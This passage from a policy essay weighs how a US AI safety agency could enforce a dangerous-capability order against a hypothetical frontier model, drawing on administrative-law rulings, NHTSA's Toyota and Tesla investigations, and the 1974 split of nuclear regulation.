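Reviewers who are busy testing can easily neglect the written record, but a court normally judges an order on the evidence the agency had when it decided. Since 1943, the Supreme Court has not let agencies defend an order with reasons they thought of later. If Heron's reviewers agreed to leave out the 38 server crashes and nobody wrote down why, the government's lawyers cannot supply the explanation a year later. Investigators also have to prove that the model the agency tested is the one Alder plans to release, which may require a subpoena for Alder's internal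 documents.

Once Alder receives notice, its engineers will look for mistakes in the test, and they know Heron better than anyone in the government. They might argue that the agency's software gave Heron tools no customer would have, or that new safeguards have already solved the problem. The evaluators who ran the test then have to spend weeks answering each point instead of testing other companies' models.

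If the statute requires a formal hearing, the people who investigated or argued the case may not advise the official who decides it. This rule is difficult for a small agency to work under. If CAISSI's only two hacking specialists both worked on Heron, the official would have to find a third elsewhere or decide without one. A fine could also require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to one when the government seeks civil penalties, and developers may claim the same right.

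### Emergency orders

An emergency order takes effect before the company gets a hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX this way on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. When the agency suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, has five days to rule on that dispute and 60 days to decide the whole appeal.

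A similar procedure for frontier models would need an evaluator and a lawyer on call, and a reviewing body with its own technical advisers. The agency would still have to explain its reasons, but with less time and less evidence. Unlike Heron's borderline score, a log of Heron breaking into a real power company would be a good basis for an emergency order.

Emergency orders would suit closed models well, because Alder could switch Heron off within hours, while a car recall takes months. Such orders would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

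Alder could also ask a court to suspend the order until the case ends. The judges would consider how likely Alder is to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and how the delay would affect the public. An appeal often takes a year or more, by which time Heron will be obsolete, so the ruling on suspension may effectively decide the case. The government would have to prepare sworn statements from its evaluators within days.

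### How courts review technical judgments

Federal judges review the agency's reasoning and do not repeat its tests. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they set aside a decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious," which in practice means that the agency ignored important evidence or gave reasons that do not support its conclusion. In *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, Hammond (2024) writes that the Supreme Court stressed in *Baltimore Gas* (1983) that agencies are better placed than judges to settle scientific questions. The court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, for licensing purposes, that buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, although the commission admitted this was uncertain.

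Agencies still lose in court when they skip a step in their reasoning. In the same month, the court ruled against NHTSA, which had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted the belts would work. The agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

Heron's case has a different kind of weakness, because its standard has no rule for counting crashed servers or for statistical uncertainty. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an NHTSA recall of Chrysler cars whose seat belt anchors had failed a test. The seat belt standard did not specify exactly where to place the test device, and Chrysler had placed it differently from NHTSA. The court held that a company cannot be in breach of a requirement it had no fair notice of. Alder's lawyers would probably rely on this ruling more than on any argument about how dangerous Heron is.

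### The effect of Loper Bright

From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required judges to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law by the agency that administers it. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may not defer to the agency merely because the ambiguity concerns a technical subject, as the law firm McCarter & English explains in its analysis of the decision's effect on AI regulation.

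Judges still defer to agencies on facts. The Supreme Court noted in *Loper Bright* that the Administrative Procedure Act makes review of policymaking and fact-finding deferential, and a law firm's commentary on JD Supra quotes that passage to counter predictions that courts would stop respecting scientific judgments. Congress can also give an agency the authority to fill in a standard. *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that *Chevron* never governed such authority. A court then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

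The statute in Heron's case forbids "substantial help" to people breaking into computers. If Congress wrote only those words, a judge would decide what they mean, and might conclude that a model violates the statute only if it helps beginners, not just experts. The 800 tasks would then measure the wrong thing. If Congress instead wrote "substantial help, as the Secretary defines it by rule," the judge would ask only whether the Secretary's definition was reasonable and properly explained, which could spare the agency years of litigation.

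In *Loper Bright*, herring fishermen objected to a rule that made them pay for the observers the government placed on their boats, because the statute did not clearly authorize the charge. A law that places evaluators inside AI companies should therefore specify who pays them.

Craig (2025) found that since the decision, lower federal courts had struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but treated other agency actions, especially orders, quite differently. She adds that many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway. Companies also presumably challenge the rules they have the best chance of defeating. Even so, the difference suggests that the agency's limit of 25 percent is more likely to be struck down than its order against Heron. But an order based on a rule that a court has struck down will normally fail too.

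*Loper Bright* left open how much weight judges will give an agency's opinion when they look for the best reading of a statute (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026, *A New Age Dawns on First Street*). To persuade a judge, an agency needs experts who can write a convincing explanation. A National Academies workshop considered whether federal staff cuts would make it harder for agencies to respond to *Loper Bright*.

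### How NHTSA regulates cars

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they can sell a new model without a federal official approving its safety first. NHTSA checks some of the cars afterward. It also investigates defects, including those that no standard covers.

The Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, is a recent example. Tesla began carrying passengers commercially in the cars in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, after certifying that they met every applicable standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind that certification and how much it relied on Tesla's view that some standards do not apply to the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

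Self-certification needs few staff before a release, which makes it attractive for an agency the size of CAISSI. It works for cars because a defect usually shows up in a few vehicles before it harms many people. According to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, NHTSA must show that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely, and that they pose an unreasonable risk, to prove a safety defect. An agency that waited for a substantial number of biological attacks before acting against a model would be far too late.

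If a manufacturer refuses a recall, the government has to sue and prove the defect at a trial, where the court gives NHTSA's conclusion no special deference. The government sued General Motors (GM) in 1983 over the brakes of 1.1 million cars. GM won in 1987 and on appeal in 1988. The advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform wrote in 2010 that NHTSA usually waits for manufacturers to recall cars voluntarily instead of using its power to order recalls.

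Informal pressure can work quickly. At a meeting on January 19, 2010, NHTSA told Toyota it expected prompt action on sticking accelerator pedals. Within hours, Toyota agreed to a recall. But a company gives in this quickly only if it believes the agency could prove its case.

### The Toyota inquiry

Between 2000 and January 2010, NHTSA received about 2,600 complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated unintentionally. Complaints rose after Toyota replaced the mechanical link between pedal and engine with an electronic one. In a February 22 letter, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) noted that NHTSA had investigated the electronics only once, in 2004. NHTSA officials had told the committee's staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers.

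Other sources give different numbers. A Congressional Research Service (2010) report counted two electrical engineers at NHTSA. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told Congress that the agency had 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, according to WardsAuto's *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*. Even by the higher estimates, NHTSA had very few people who could have checked Toyota's software.

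The 2004 investigation began with 37 complaints. Within three weeks, the lead investigator had excluded 27 of them by leaving out long episodes in which the brakes reportedly failed to stop the car. He assumed that braking would always stop the car, and inferred that these drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Before a technical meeting, he told Toyota's contact, a former NHTSA employee, that the company could disregard some of his suggested topics because he was "not very knowledgeable on this system." NHTSA closed the case in less than five months. The House committee found no sign that anyone at the agency had consulted an electronics expert or critically examined what Toyota told it.

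In August 2009 a Lexus with a floor mat from another model crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Toyota recalled millions of cars whose pedals could get caught on floor mats, and then millions more with pedals that stuck. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the software was also to blame, and in March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA for help.

NASA's engineers spent ten months on the problem. They analyzed more than 280,000 lines of code, looked for combinations of faults that the car's safety systems would miss, and helped bombard cars with electromagnetic radiation, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation release (2019). They found no electronic flaw that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. They identified two theoretical ways for it to happen, a software failure that the backup processor did not detect and a pair of faults in the pedal sensors that mimicked a driver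 pressing the pedal, but found no evidence that either had happened on the road.

NHTSA meanwhile examined 58 crashes, choosing cars that were likely to have event data recorders, which record data from the last seconds before an impact. After it excluded cases with unusable data or another obvious explanation, 40 remained. A floor mat had caused one. NHTSA attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and in 29 of those the recorder data showed that the driver had never touched the brake. Investigators in the 1980s mostly had to rely on wreckage and witnesses. A legal duty on AI developers to keep logs of what their models do would give investigators similar evidence.

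The 2004 investigators were probably right about the electronics, but they had not done the work needed to know it. They were partly wrong about the brakes. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that if the accelerator sticks wide open and the driver pumps the brakes, the brakes can lose the power to stop the car. The 2004 definition had excluded complaints of this type.

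The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to check how it and NASA had reached their conclusions about Toyota. NASA's analysts said that no practical amount of testing can guarantee that software is free of faults, and that the structure of Toyota's code had prevented some automated checks. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert who had studied the code testified that a small memory error could leave the throttle open. Qualified people can disagree about software even after months with the source code, and frontier models are much harder to inspect than throttle software.

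Toyota paid $48.8 million in civil penalties after NHTSA investigated whether several of its recalls had come too late. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five business days of identifying it, and Toyota took more than four months to report its sticking pedals. NHTSA's lawyers could prove this from the dates on documents, without help from a software engineer. A small AI agency would likewise find it easier to enforce deadlines for reporting incidents than limits on what a model can do.

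### Audits of NHTSA's defects office

NHTSA said in 2011 that it would hire more electronics specialists as needed and as funding allowed. According to Claims Journal (2012), a National Academies panel then advised the agency to learn how manufacturers design safety into electronics and how to investigate faults that leave no physical trace.

The Transportation Department's inspector general has repeatedly examined the NHTSA office that investigates vehicle defects. An audit in October 2011 found that the office had no systematic way to determine how many investigators it needed, train them or decide when to call in outside experts (Automotive Fleet's *DOT Report Recommends NHTSA Reform How It Identifies Defects* (2011)). Three years later, a workforce assessment was still unfinished, according to testimony by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2014). By then GM had recalled 8.6 million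 cars in the United States in a few months, many of them for an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. An audit of NHTSA's handling of that defect criticized the agency's data analysis, staff numbers, training and use of its authority over manufacturers (Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015)).

*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the latest audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, credits NHTSA's investigations office with reorganizing and modernizing its data systems, but makes 12 more recommendations. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and the engineering analysis that follows within a year, Motor1 reports. It missed its targets in 33 of the 35 investigations the auditors sampled. Even investigations finished on schedule would be too slow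 for AI. Z.ai, for example, replaced GLM-5.2 within 60 days.

### NHTSA's staff for driving software

NHTSA had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026, a drop of 30 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Its budget for enforcement programs, excluding salaries, fell from $19.3 million in fiscal 2025 to $15.7 million in 2026. NHTSA requests a staff of 544 in its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

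The team that oversees self-driving cars had only about seven members before the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, then led by Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, dismissed several in 2025. One of the dismissed engineers told The Washington Post that people in the federal government who could adequately understand Tesla's safety case were now "almost nonexistent," according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. Senator Cantwell said in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee that at one point only four people were left on the team.

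Cantwell also said that NHTSA had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. A law firm's review on Mondaq, however, describes the agency's enforcement as aggressive, with more than 30 investigations opened or upgraded since January 2025. Both may be right, because the law firm did not compare 2025 with 2024.

NHTSA has continued to take on difficult software cases. In March 2026 it moved its investigation of Tesla's self-driving system to the engineering stage, to examine whether the system detects when its cameras have poor visibility (Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026)). NHTSA (2026) also opened an inquiry into the self-driving company Waymo to find out whether a December 2025 software recall had stopped its cars from driving past stopped school buses. The agency would likewise have to determine whether any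 safeguards that Alder added to Heron had solved the problem.

NHTSA has no standard for self-driving software, but it can act in these cases without one. It still plans to ask the public how to design objective, repeatable tests, according to its entry in a list of planned rules published by the Office of Management and Budget. An AI regulator with similar authority over defects could act against an obviously dangerous model while still writing its first standard. But it would have to prove the danger separately in each case, using specialists who are as scarce in AI as they are at NHTSA.

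### Whether NIST should enforce

NIST could lose the cooperation its measurement work depends on if it enforced standards. Developers let CAISI test models before release partly because it cannot punish them. If the center could fine Alder, Alder's lawyers would want to approve every email its engineers sent it. McBride (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* that even evaluating specific AI systems gives interest groups a reason to influence the results, which could damage NIST's reputation for objectivity in all its work.

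Aviation provides some evidence for this view. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. It soon recognized that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before passing on what it has learned, and the program is still running.

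NIST also has little experience forcing anyone to comply. In the 1970s and 1980s it tried to set federal software standards, and a paper published by Lawfare argues that the failure of that effort led to the voluntary frameworks it writes today. When it investigates building collapses, it can enter sites and demand documents. But a 2002 law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so people can answer its questions with less fear of being sued over what it concludes.

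The case for combining the two jobs is that experts are scarce. A separate enforcer would need at least eight specialists to cover the main risks, or it would have to accept whatever CAISSI and Alder told it. If those eight came from CAISSI, the center would lose between a quarter and two-fifths of its staff. Brookings recommends concentrating evaluation in one permanent agency with well-paid, nonpartisan experts, but does not ask for that agency to issue orders. An enforcer could also borrow experts, as NHTSA did from NASA, but the study they worked on took ten months.

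Cooperation may be less fragile than NIST's defenders fear. The FDA can reject drug companies' products, yet they give it enormous amounts of data because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. If Congress made testing compulsory, Alder would have to hand over Heron whether or not it trusted the testers. Alder could still be unhelpful in small ways, such as not mentioning the settings that bring out Heron's full ability.

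Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would avoid much of the problem by having the government act as a referee. Under his proposal, described in an opinion article on his website, the government would determine which AI products are safest, and other companies would have to match them to earn a benefit or avoid a sanction. Comparing models is CAISI's main strength. But the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to release, and a company that faced a sanction would go to court over its ranking, just as Alder would over its score.

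A workable compromise would leave testing at CAISSI and put the investigators, lawyers and deciding official in a separate office, with a legal right to consult CAISSI's experts within days. The office would automatically receive the results of compulsory tests, but what developers told CAISSI in voluntary research would stay confidential unless it revealed an imminent danger. The office would still need two or three technical people of its own, because lawyers who cannot read a log will not know what to ask for.

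### The nuclear split of 1974

Congress faced a related question about nuclear power. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to promote the nuclear industry and also regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of putting promotion first. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as the commission assumed.

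The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its regulatory staff became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 1975, and its research and promotion work went to a new agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Most of the scientists and laboratories went to the new agency, so Congress gave the regulator its own research office and told other agencies to provide it with research services. The regulator could therefore decide for itself which experiments to pay for at the national laboratories.

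After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator despite the new structure.

This history only partly supports keeping NIST out of enforcement. When Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974, the engineers who reviewed reactors stayed with the officials who licensed them. CAISI also does some promotion, because it is supposed to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. Removing that task would follow the 1974 example more closely than separating CAISI's testers from an enforcer.

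The Atomic Energy Commission also had thousands of employees to divide, so both successors began with enough staff to do their jobs. It was a standalone agency, whereas the three main proposals in Congress would put the AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Even if the regulator were independent of NIST, it would answer to a secretary who is also responsible for promoting the companies it regulates.
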